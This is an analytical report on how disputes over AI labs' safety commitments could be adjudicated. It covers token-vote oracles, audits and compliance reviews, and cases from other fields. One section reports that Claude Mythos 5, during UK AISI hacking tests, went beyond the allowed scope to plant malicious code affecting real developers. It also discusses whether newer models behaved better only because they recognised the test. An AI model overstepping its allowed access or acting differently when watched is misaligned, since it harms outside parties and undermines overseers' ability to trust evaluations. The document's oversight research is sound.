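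Two features of the experiment could also have raised the scores. The researchers relied only on the prompt to limit the models to information from before UMA's decision, so a model could have found the result while searching. The sample also seems to include easier cases than its description suggests. In the sequence Wen and colleagues describe as typical, somebody disputes the first proposal but nobody disputes the second. A bet like that settles without a final token vote, and the second answer may have been obvious by the time somebody proposed it.

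The prediction experiment used 549 disputed bets and 549 undisputed ones, and the best model scored 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation, and that clear wording does not play a decisive role. The large share of "too early" results is consistent with the claim about outside events, since nobody can tell from a bet's rules that someone will propose an answer too soon. But the data don't establish the claim about wording. The models may have been bad at noticing ambiguity, and the most expensive disputes described above were mostly about wording. The result is a reason not to rely on a model to judge whether the text of a lab's commitment is clear.

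Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several AI models together could correct one another's mistakes. The test used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an exchange whose own staff settle its bets, and gave three models the same web pages on each question. The best single model matched Kalshi's answer 82.42 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised that only to 83.43 percent.

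If the three models had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority would have been right about 91 percent of the time. But they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, for example, Llama was also wrong in 77 percent of cases. A larger jury is safer when its jurors err independently, which these three models did not do because they were trained on much the same material.

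Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and change their answers. Their joint accuracy was 76.11 percent, well below any model working alone. Kota attributes this to confident models talking the others out of correct answers, but the study's counts do not support that explanation. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better, while the debating group got about 80 more questions wrong than a plain majority vote had. Most of the extra errors must have arisen before the debate. When all three models initially agreed, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for unanimous answers in the first arrangement. The two arrangements used different prompts, which may explain the difference.

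Disagreement among the models signals a hard question. When all three gave the same answer with above-average confidence, which happened on 47 percent of questions, they matched Kalshi 97.87 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time. An operator could let models settle the first group and send the rest to people. That would save a lot of work on sports results, but probably less on claims about labs. In Kota's breakdown by category, the weighted vote matched Kalshi on 93 percent of sports questions but on only 58 percent of the 50 questions about companies.

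One of the failures in Kota's study would be especially dangerous in a safety dispute. The three models were asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of that year. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered "no" because they treated the lack of a report as evidence that nothing had happened. In a dispute about a lab, the important records are usually private, so a model that reasoned this way would clear a developer because the developer had published nothing.

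### A vote with a reviewer above it

Liu and colleagues argue that the basic fault in UMA and Augur is that the vote is final. If somebody captures it, nobody else in the system can rule that the winning answer was false. The token's price may fall, but that loss has no fixed relation to the attacker's gain, and it doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated. The main example Liu and colleagues give is the Ukrainian bet.

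One proposal would add a more trusted second tier above the voters. As on UMA, people would propose answers and others could challenge them. For each challenged bet, the system would estimate the most anyone could gain from a false result, *G*, and the share of the vote needed to control the result, *a*. It would hold the vote only if voters had committed at least *G*/*a* of their own money to that question. If *G* is $650,000 and *a* is 65 percent, UMA's threshold, voters must commit $1 million, so an attacker would have to risk at least $650,000 to control the result.

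The bet pays out as soon as the vote decides it, but the voters' money stays locked for a period, which Liu and colleagues set at 48 hours in their calculations. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the second tier. If the reviewers find that the vote was wrong, they leave the payout in place and compensate the people who lost out with money taken from those who backed the false answer. The design also prevents voters from pledging the same money too many times, so a voter with $1 million could not be the only backer of two questions that each required $600,000.

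Voters would receive a fee, and each question's backers would share it in proportion to their stakes. To see how large the fee would have to be, Liu and colleagues ran simulations using 3,029 challenged Polymarket bets and the stakes that UMA's voters held at the time. They tested three average costs of checking an answer: 20 cents for an AI-assisted search, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time and $4 for about twenty minutes. Total fees of about $20, $120 and $480, respectively, were enough in 99 percent of the bets that could go ahead. Even the highest fee is less than UMA's usual $750 bond.

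The simulation also showed a weakness in the current UMA system. For 24 of the bets, the voters' combined stakes were less than the design required. In the model, a false result in those bets would have been worth more than the tokens needed to control the vote.

Twenty minutes is not enough to judge a dispute about a frontier AI model. If an expert needed two working days at $150 an hour, checking would cost $2,400, or 600 times the highest figure in the simulation. Fees in the model rise in proportion to the cost of checking, so the $480 in fees would become $288,000. That is affordable for a dispute about a major product, though somebody would have to agree to pay it in advance. The fees are low partly because the system often needs only one or two very large holders to take part. It would do little to spread the voting power that the Journal found concentrated in a few wallets, and would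 rely on the threat of review to keep those holders honest.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that would often fail in lab disputes. Liu and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, that voters can find it from public evidence, that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the second tier then rules correctly. They exclude ambiguous bets, citing those on Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's bitcoin as examples. Of the three Polymarket cases, their design would have helped only with the remaining one, about Ukraine, and the false "yes" would still have paid out. Similarly, a wrong "no breach" ruling might let a company release a model before reviewers punished the voters, and taking their money would not undo the release.

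The design therefore depends mostly on the second tier, but it does not specify who should sit on it. Its members would need to be competent, independent and hard to bribe, because the voters' honesty depends on what they expect these reviewers to do. The reviewers would also have to decide the largest disputes alone. If a finding of "no breach" were worth $500 million to a developer, voters would have to commit about $769 million before a vote could begin. If they did not have that much, the question would go directly to the second tier.

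## What does an independent adjudicator of AI safety claims need?

Putting trusted reviewers above a token vote helps only if somebody can find suitable reviewers. Researchers have proposed several kinds of outside expert to examine AI companies, but most would test models or check company records. Few would have the authority to decide who is right when a company and a critic disagree.

### Testing, checking and deciding

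An evaluator tests what a model can do, an auditor checks a company's claims, and an adjudicator decides disputes.

| | Evaluator | Auditor | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model do? | Is what the company says about itself true? | Did the company break its promise? |
| Who starts the work | Usually the developer, by giving access | Usually the developer, by hiring the auditor | Either side in a dispute |
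| Main sources | Tests of the model | The developer's records and staff | Evidence and argument from both sides |
| Result | A measurement | A report | A decision that binds both sides |

Settling the accusation against the imaginary developer Calder would require all three. An evaluator could repeat the biology trial with more novices, and an auditor could find out when the red team finished. But neither would have the job of deciding what the "and" in Calder's promise means, or which side should lose if the larger trial is also inconclusive.

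Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An adjudicator, unlike an evaluator, must turn a finding like this into a decision, so it needs a standard of proof.

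When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. That is a reasonable way to write a technical summary for a company's own report on its model, but an adjudicator can't let a party to the dispute edit its decision.

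The more ambitious proposals also centre on evaluation and audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or company, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. The audits it proposes would combine the two, and auditors would have deep access to private information, so that customers, insurers and governments could trust the result. None of this requires anyone to make an accusation. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or might sell them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organisations would also gain work and influence if audits became normal.

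### How a compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal closest to judging whether a safety commitment was met. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

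Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including law firms and consultants. They rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for reputation, handling confidential information and experience of compliance work, but poorly for knowledge of AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the most about AI but have the least experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two, although it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake when several firms share the work.

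The evidence a reviewer sees largely determines which breaches they can find. Board minutes might show that the directors approved a testing policy, and an internal report might show that a team ran the test. But an interview could reveal that the team skipped a step, and system logs could prove it. A reviewer who saw only minutes and organisation charts would find nothing wrong.

Next, somebody has to turn the framework's promises into criteria a reviewer can check. The reviewer can grade the promises as written, which takes little effort but leaves vague wording open to interpretation. Or the company can break each promise into controls, specific measures that are either in place or not, and the reviewer can test a random sample of them. If the promise is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people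 to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. Companies can also have their processes graded on a five-level maturity scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

Controls make a review more consistent, but whoever writes them also interprets the promise. Under the proposal, the company or a firm it hires writes them. Calder could write a control that required outside red-teaming only for biologically capable models with more than 1,000 customers, which would settle the dispute over "and" in its favour before the review began. An adjudicator would therefore have to work from the commitment as Calder published it.

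Homewood and colleagues offer three versions of the review, and companies can mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as board minutes | Also internal reports, process records and staff interviews | Also working messages, logs and tests of the model |
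| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a bad result | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

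They consider the first two versions within reach for leading companies. A critic would learn from the minimalist version only that a review had taken place. The more ambitious version could uncover a skipped test and delay a release, which would be a real improvement on a company checking itself.

Even in the comprehensive version, the company keeps a lot of control. It hires the reviewer, defines the key areas, and may withhold sources it considers especially sensitive. It can also decide where it has fallen short by choosing which findings it agrees with. None of the three versions gives a critic a way to start a review or challenge its result. Much of this is probably because the reviews are voluntary and have to be attractive enough for a company to agree to them.

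Adding consequences could also make evidence harder to get. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, because their pay depends on the company's success, or because an admission could help someone sue. Those pressures would be stronger if the reviewer could stop a release. Credibly anonymous interviews and whistleblower protections would help, but in a small team the company may still guess who talked.

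### Can an auditor rule out deception?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At Level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At Level 2, auditors would see more private information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. At Level 3, they would take still less on trust. At Level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

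They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also ask companies and governments to pay for research and trials of Levels 3 and 4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The audits available today are weakest at detecting omissions, which is a serious limitation in a dispute because many accusations against a lab are that it left something out.

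Penalties can make up for some of the missing assurance. Suppose a finding of breach would cost a developer $20 million, and the developer holds a log that proves the breach. If it hides the log, the auditor has a probability *d* of finding out, and the developer then loses the $20 million plus a penalty *P* for concealment. Hiding the log costs more on average than handing it over only if

*P* > $20 million × (1 − *d*)/*d*

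If an auditor has a 50 percent chance of discovering the log, the penalty must therefore exceed $20 million to deter concealment. If the chance is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed $180 million. At 10 percent, California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would deter concealment only if a finding of breach cost the company less than about $111,000. With today's limited audits, an adjudicator would need either much better access or much heavier penalties than any current arrangement provides.

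Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold, for example after a major model update. An adjudicator deciding whether a company complied on a past date has an easier task, if someone kept the records from that date.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

An adjudicator's main advantage over a public vote is access to confidential evidence. Token holders can judge only public evidence, because a company can't safely send its logs to thousands of anonymous people. It could show them to three named people who have signed a confidentiality agreement and would lose their reputations if they leaked the logs. Those three could also question the staff who ran a test, which is often the quickest way to find out what happened.

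Anthropic's terms for METR show how much access can vary. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of misalignment risks as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on the company's internal Risk Report. In September 2026, Anthropic signed a broader agreement for METR to investigate several incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. An adjudicator would have to control its own timetable, because otherwise a company could wait for the adjudicator's access to expire.

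Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. The judges would then depend on the summary, so someone other than the company should choose and test the system that writes it. Homewood and colleagues add supervised reading rooms and a record of every file a reviewer opens.

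These precautions do not remove the risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. In one case, a person who found a weakness during a cloud security review later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. The weights of a leading AI model would be a far more valuable target, but most disputes about a commitment depend on test records and messages, so the judges would rarely need the weights.

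Secrecy also puts the critic at a disadvantage, because they can't answer evidence they haven't seen. The critic could appoint an expert to read the material under the same restrictions as the judges and respond to it in private. This would be fairer, but the critic would have to trust an expert who couldn't explain the most important points to them. The adjudicator should decide what to remove from the published ruling, because the company has a reason to redact embarrassing material. But judges may fail to recognise a dangerous detail, so the company should first have a few days to object to particular passages.

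### Two assessments of one incident

In October 2026, two organisations with access to the same private evidence published separate assessments of the same event. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. During the tests, the model tried to plant harmful code in software maintained by a real developer who was not involved in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

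AISI (2026) called the episode "a serious incident" although it had found no real-world harm, and Anthropic also judged the model's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared and found far less of this behaviour in newer models.

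Anthropic and AISI differed over why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought improved training might have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved cautiously because they recognised the test.

AISI's evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for another newer model, Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models considered in their written reasoning that their conduct might be under test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs.

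Suppose Mythos 5.1 is as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacks when it recognises a test. For the attack rate to fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent, it would have to recognise 99.5 percent of the tests. That seems high, so training probably accounts for some of the drop. But a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing, and this rough calculation can't show how Mythos 5.1 would behave where nothing looked like a test.

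Evidence about how Anthropic trained the newer models might help settle the question. Järviniemi and colleagues had unredacted transcripts, which is more than almost any outsider gets, but they say they lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. An adjudicator in their position would need the power to demand this information, since it mattered most to the remaining disagreement.

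Neither organisation was neutral, because Anthropic was assessing its own model and AISI was assessing events in its own test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI admitted it had also set up some tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. An adjudicator might have to divide responsibility between the developer and the tester, and neither of them should make that decision.

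Their agreement is also less independent than it might seem from two separate reports, because the organisations shared and discussed their findings as they worked. That cooperation was sensible for an investigation into causes, and AISI has since begun sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. All of this would be useful evidence on whether Anthropic broke a commitment, but AISI's report does not rule on that question because AISI set out to explain the behaviour and see how common it was.

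### From an audit to a ruling

The critic of Calder needs a right to bring a complaint and to get an answer, which a critic who writes to California's attorney general has no right to. An adjudicator should at least give reasons for rejecting a complaint. But if anyone can complain for free, competitors might use the procedure to harass one another. To discourage this, the adjudicator could ask for the exact promise and some evidence of a breach, and charge a small deposit that it returns unless the complaint is frivolous. Employees should be able to complain without revealing their names to the company.

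Both sides then need a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues would give an audited company structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. The critic needs the same opportunity, because they might know a member of Calder's red team who remembers the dates differently, and an auditor who spoke only to Calder would never hear that account.

The adjudicator also needs the power to demand documents and testimony. A voluntary scheme can't jail anyone for refusing, but it can adopt a rule that the judges will assume any relevant record a company withholds supports the critic. This works only if the judges know the record exists. Calder should therefore have to preserve its files as soon as a complaint arrives and provide a list of them before the judges decide which to read.

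A published decision should answer the questions about fact, wording, measurement and judgement separately. Other companies would then learn how the adjudicator reads words like "adequate", and could write clearer promises. A set of reasoned decisions might clarify these commitments more than any single ruling, if the adjudicator follows its earlier decisions or explains any departure from them.

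An appeal is necessary because the first panel will sometimes be wrong, but it also gives the loser a way to delay. One solution is to set a short deadline and limit appeals to the meaning of the promise and the fairness of the procedure, where a second panel can help most. The first decision should normally apply during the appeal, so Calder would have to keep the model off sale and would lose money even if it won.

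Finally, the ruling needs a consequence that both sides know in advance. Homewood and colleagues' idea of delaying certain actions until the company complies would work well if the adjudicator, not the company, decided which findings counted. A company might still refuse to obey. In California, a large developer could promise in its published safety framework to follow the adjudicator's rulings. Ignoring one would then probably be a breach of the framework, which the state can penalise. The developer could later delete the promise, so the agreement should cover everything it did before leaving the scheme. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House Accord have no announced powers of this kind.

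### Choosing and paying the judges

A company that appoints its own judge can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for auditors, an accreditation scheme, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. For disputes, the two sides could choose from the accredited list, or the scheme could draw names at random. Whoever controls the list would then have great influence over the results. Brundage and colleagues would give the government the final say on the oversight body's standards, which would give the body legitimacy but also give politicians a way to pressure it.

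Payment creates a similar problem, because auditors want to keep large clients. Homewood and colleagues note that small firms may be most susceptible, since one developer could provide much of their income, while a famous firm has more reputation to lose. Auditors who work without pay still depend on developers for access. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to examine the model and will need it again for the next one. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that hires the judges, which researchers have tested in other industries. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so each would supply a large share of the money and could threaten to leave.

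Judges may also hope to work for the companies they judge, or may have recently left them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for anyone moving between the industry and audit work, in either direction. A two-year wait would remove much of the temptation, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand current models, and their knowledge would be several model generations out of date by the time the wait ended.

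The shortage of experts makes all of these remedies harder to apply. METR evaluated Mythos 5 before its release, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, is investigating the company's incidents and will examine the one at AISI. It may know more about Anthropic's models than any other outside organisation, but it would be an awkward judge of a dispute about Mythos 5 because it would have to rule on its own earlier conclusions. METR could instead appear as a witness before judges who had played no part in the testing. The judges wouldn't need to be able to run the tests themselves, but they would need to know enough to question the people who did, or they might just believe the most confident expert.

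## How have independent adjudicators performed in other fields?

No independent adjudicator has yet ruled on whether an AI company kept a safety commitment, so evidence about how adjudicators behave must come from other fields. An experiment with pollution auditors in India shows that auditors' behavior depends heavily on who pays them. The committees that rule on credit derivatives consist of firms with money at stake. In medical trials, researchers can compare a central panel's answers with those of local doctors. At the World Trade Organization, one government shut down the appeal court.

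### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions, and traditionally they chose and paid the auditor. An auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took this as a sign that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

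The researchers moved about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, to a different audit system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

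At the factories that still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of soot and dust readings were over the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 percent were over it. The auditors also reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

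The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where they had been assigned by lot. Their dishonesty therefore came largely from the way factories hired and paid them. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

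About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, probably because the regulator rarely punished anyone else severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

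An honest audit of an AI company would probably work the same way, changing the company's behaviour only if a bad result had serious consequences.

An AI version of the payment scheme would face problems that the experiment avoided. The researchers supplied the money in the central fund, so the experiment did not test whether companies would pay into one. The regulator also told the factories to take part, whereas an AI company can leave a voluntary scheme. Random checks deter less when there are few audits. If each audit has a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one check, compared with 36 percent for an auditor who falsifies two. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a scheme could afford to recheck every audit and should do so.

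Gujarat's auditors visited a factory for about a day, three times a year. An AI auditor would need much longer to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases an auditor might stay with a client for more than a year. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that recent American experience shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

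The rechecks worked because a second team could measure existing pollution at the same outlet. A second team could similarly rerun a test of an AI model if the company had kept that version of the model and the test settings. It could not recheck a forecast that a safeguard will stop a future attack.

### Judges with money on the answer

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays out if the company defaults or restructures its debts on worse terms for lenders. Many contracts can depend on one company, so the market needs a single answer on whether this has happened. Five regional committees decide, and their rulings bind everyone who used the standard terms.

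The voting members are banks that deal in these contracts and funds that invest in them, so a member can gain or lose money through its own vote. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review commissioned by the industry's trade association, explains that the rules allow for ten banks and five funds, although fewer have been willing to serve. The most important rulings need 80 percent of the votes. If neither answer gets that many, three outside reviewers hear both sides and make the final decision.

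The committees are fast compared with courts. They dealt with 142 questions in five years, answering about 20 percent within a week and 57 percent within 30 days. Most people who gave the review an opinion thought the committees generally reached the right result, though nine of those consulted were committee members.

The review still identified conflicts of interest as the greatest risk to the system. Like the UMA voters with bets on the questions they decide, a bank's representative could know how much the bank stood to gain from each answer. Under the rules, a member with a conflict still had to vote unless it, or a company in its group, was the borrower in question.

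In late 2025 the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had to decide when the packaging manufacturer Ardagh had restructured its debts. The date can matter a great deal, because a contract covers only events during its term. Ardagh completed the restructuring on November 12, but enough of its lenders had committed themselves to the plan weeks earlier. The EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) records how the eleven members voted on whether a restructuring had already occurred by each of five dates:

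| By this date in 2025 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 | 4 | 7 |
| October 27 | 4 | 7 |
| October 29 | 5 | 6 |
| November 5 | 5 | 6 |
| November 12 | 11 | 0 |

All three funds voted "no" on the first four dates, while the banks were divided. The record names every voter but doesn't give their positions in Ardagh's debt, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone voted for their own profit. Neither side got the required nine of eleven votes on the first four questions, so those questions went to outside review. According to *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) by Jones Day, the law firm for the "yes" side, this was the first such referral in almost a decade and affected contracts with a face value of more than $3.5 billion.

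The reviewers were three senior English barristers, whom the EMEA Determinations Committee had chosen by 11 votes to none. They received written arguments from both sides and a statement of agreed facts, and held a hearing on December 9. Their *Decision* (External Review Panel of the Determinations Committee, 2025), published six days later, was a unanimous "yes" on all four dates. Under a simple-majority rule, the committee itself would have answered "no".

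The dispute was about a rule that a restructuring counts once the borrower has agreed it with enough lenders "to bind" all of them. The "yes" side argued that those lenders only needed to have the power to bind the others. The reviewers rejected that argument but accepted another, that a contract binds people as soon as they make it, even if conditions remain before anyone carries it out. The "no" side replied that only minor conditions could remain, and its barrister described "minor" in several ways, including administrative, immaterial and likely to happen. The reviewers wrote that "a test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive" and pointed out that the committee hadn't known which conditions were still outstanding.

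This is good evidence that a small panel of lawyers can settle a dispute over wording quickly and give reasons that others can use. The reviewers took about three weeks from their first meeting. They would probably have interpreted the "and" in the promise made by Calder, the imaginary developer, just as well. But they said they could not safely rely on the committee's earlier rulings because the information on each was so "skeletal". A body that rules on AI commitments should therefore publish full reasons from its first case.

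The case shows much less about disputes over evidence, because both sides agreed on the facts and the committees may consider only information that is public or that they can publish. The ISDA review acknowledges that a committee can therefore be unable to find that a default occurred even when one did. The same rule would exclude most of the logs and test results from a dispute about an AI company.

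AI companies would also make worse committee members than banks. A bank may buy protection in one case and sell it in the next, so a biased ruling that helps it today could cost it money later. An AI developer would nearly always want a lenient reading, because it could be accused next. The committee would therefore need to include critics or independent members. The review suggested adding about three independent lawyers, such as retired judges, who could block an 80 percent majority by voting together. Most of the regulators it consulted preferred an independent panel for all questions about defaults.

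The panel ruled quickly, but the payout was still slow. After the ruling, Arini, a fund that had sold protection on Ardagh, challenged the use of some of Ardagh's notes in the auction that would set the payout amount. The EMEA Determinations Committee rejected the challenge in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh's Auction* (2026). It then scheduled the auction for March 11, 2026, five months after somebody first raised the question. That is longer than the roughly three months Anthropic took to get from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

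The industry has since changed who controls the rules. Previously, only the committees could amend them, according to the law firm Ashurst. ISDA (2025) proposed a separate governance committee that could not make changes affecting live cases. The new committee's members still come from the market, but it and ISDA have since chosen S&P Global Market Intelligence as an independent administrator (ISDA, 2026). AI companies could adopt the ban on mid-case changes immediately, which would stop a developer from rewriting its safety framework while someone was deciding whether it had broken the old version.

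### Does a central panel change the answer?

In a large medical trial, doctors at each hospital record whether a patient has had an event such as a stroke. Many trials then send the records to a central committee of experts, who make their own judgement. In stroke trials, the committee may receive brain scans or video, and the researchers usually rely on its judgement, according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* These trials often keep both sets of judgements, so researchers can compare them to see how much difference the committee made.

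In clinical trials, having a central committee judge outcomes instead of local assessors made no difference, on average, to the measured effect of treatment. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. It measured each treatment's effect with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. It then divided the local assessors' odds ratio by the committee's. For example, a local figure of 0.76 and a committee figure of 0.80 would give 0.95, meaning that the local assessors had made the treatment look better. The combined result was 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

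That doesn't mean companies can safely judge themselves. In 35 of the trials, the local assessors did not know which treatment a patient had received, so they could not have favoured one even if they had wanted to. An AI company always knows whose model it is testing. The trials in which assessors knew the treatment are a closer comparison, but there are few of them:

| Did local assessors know the treatment? | How the committee got its cases | Trials | Local result divided by committee's (95% interval) |
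|---|---|---|---|
| No | Various | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Yes | Found independently of the local assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Yes | Local assessors identified them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The figure of 0.76 would be a large bias in favour of the treatment, but it comes from two trials and could be due to chance. Chance would not easily explain the differences among the three groups, however. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues conclude that committees may matter most when local assessors know which treatment each patient received and mistakes are likely. Evidence from cancer trials of this kind is consistent with that conclusion. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local doctors slightly overestimated how well drugs delayed worsening of the disease, but not how often tumours responded.

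A committee that reviews only the strokes local doctors report can reject a false report but can't find a stroke the doctors missed. An adjudicator who saw only the incidents a developer chose to report would have the same problem.

Reviewers can also disagree about many individual cases without changing the overall result. In a European stroke trial, central reviewers scored each patient's disability from recorded interviews. Their scores differed from the local ones 25.8 percent of the time, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, but both sets of scores led to the same conclusion about all three treatments. The differences largely cancel out when some scores go up and others go down in every group of patients. A dispute about an AI company has no large group to average over, so it is more like a dispute about one patient, where a second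 opinion that differs a quarter of the time could easily change the result.

The standard of proof can change a result too. The heart failure trial PARAGON-HF gave a borderline result when researchers used the central committee's decisions. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* notes that the result became nominally positive when they used the local doctors' reports. It also became positive when experts reviewed the cases again under looser criteria that counted probable events as well as confirmed ones. The committee may have rejected some real cases because the paperwork was incomplete. If an adjudicator of AI safety commitments demanded complete records before finding a breach, a developer that kept poor records would benefit.

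Experts could judge some AI disputes blind, as adjudicators do when they aren't told which treatment a patient received. They could grade answers about biology without knowing whether the answers came from the disputed model, an older model or a person with a textbook, and without knowing what score would count as crossing the threshold. Removing the company's name would also protect some confidential information. Experts might still recognise a model's style, or guess the developer because there are only a few leading ones. Blinding also would not help with a question such as whether Calder's safeguards were adequate, because the judges would need to know how Calder intended to sell the model.

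Medical committees also judge events that have already happened. A panel reviewing an AI system could judge with similar confidence whether the system gave dangerous instructions in a test. But it would have to predict whether those instructions would let a real person build a weapon, and the agreement between doctors and committees is not evidence that experts would agree on such predictions.

### An appeal court without judges

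The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. It had seven members, three of whom sat on each case, and they served four-year terms, renewable once. A losing government could rarely block a ruling, because rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. But appointments needed every member's consent, so a single government could veto a judge.

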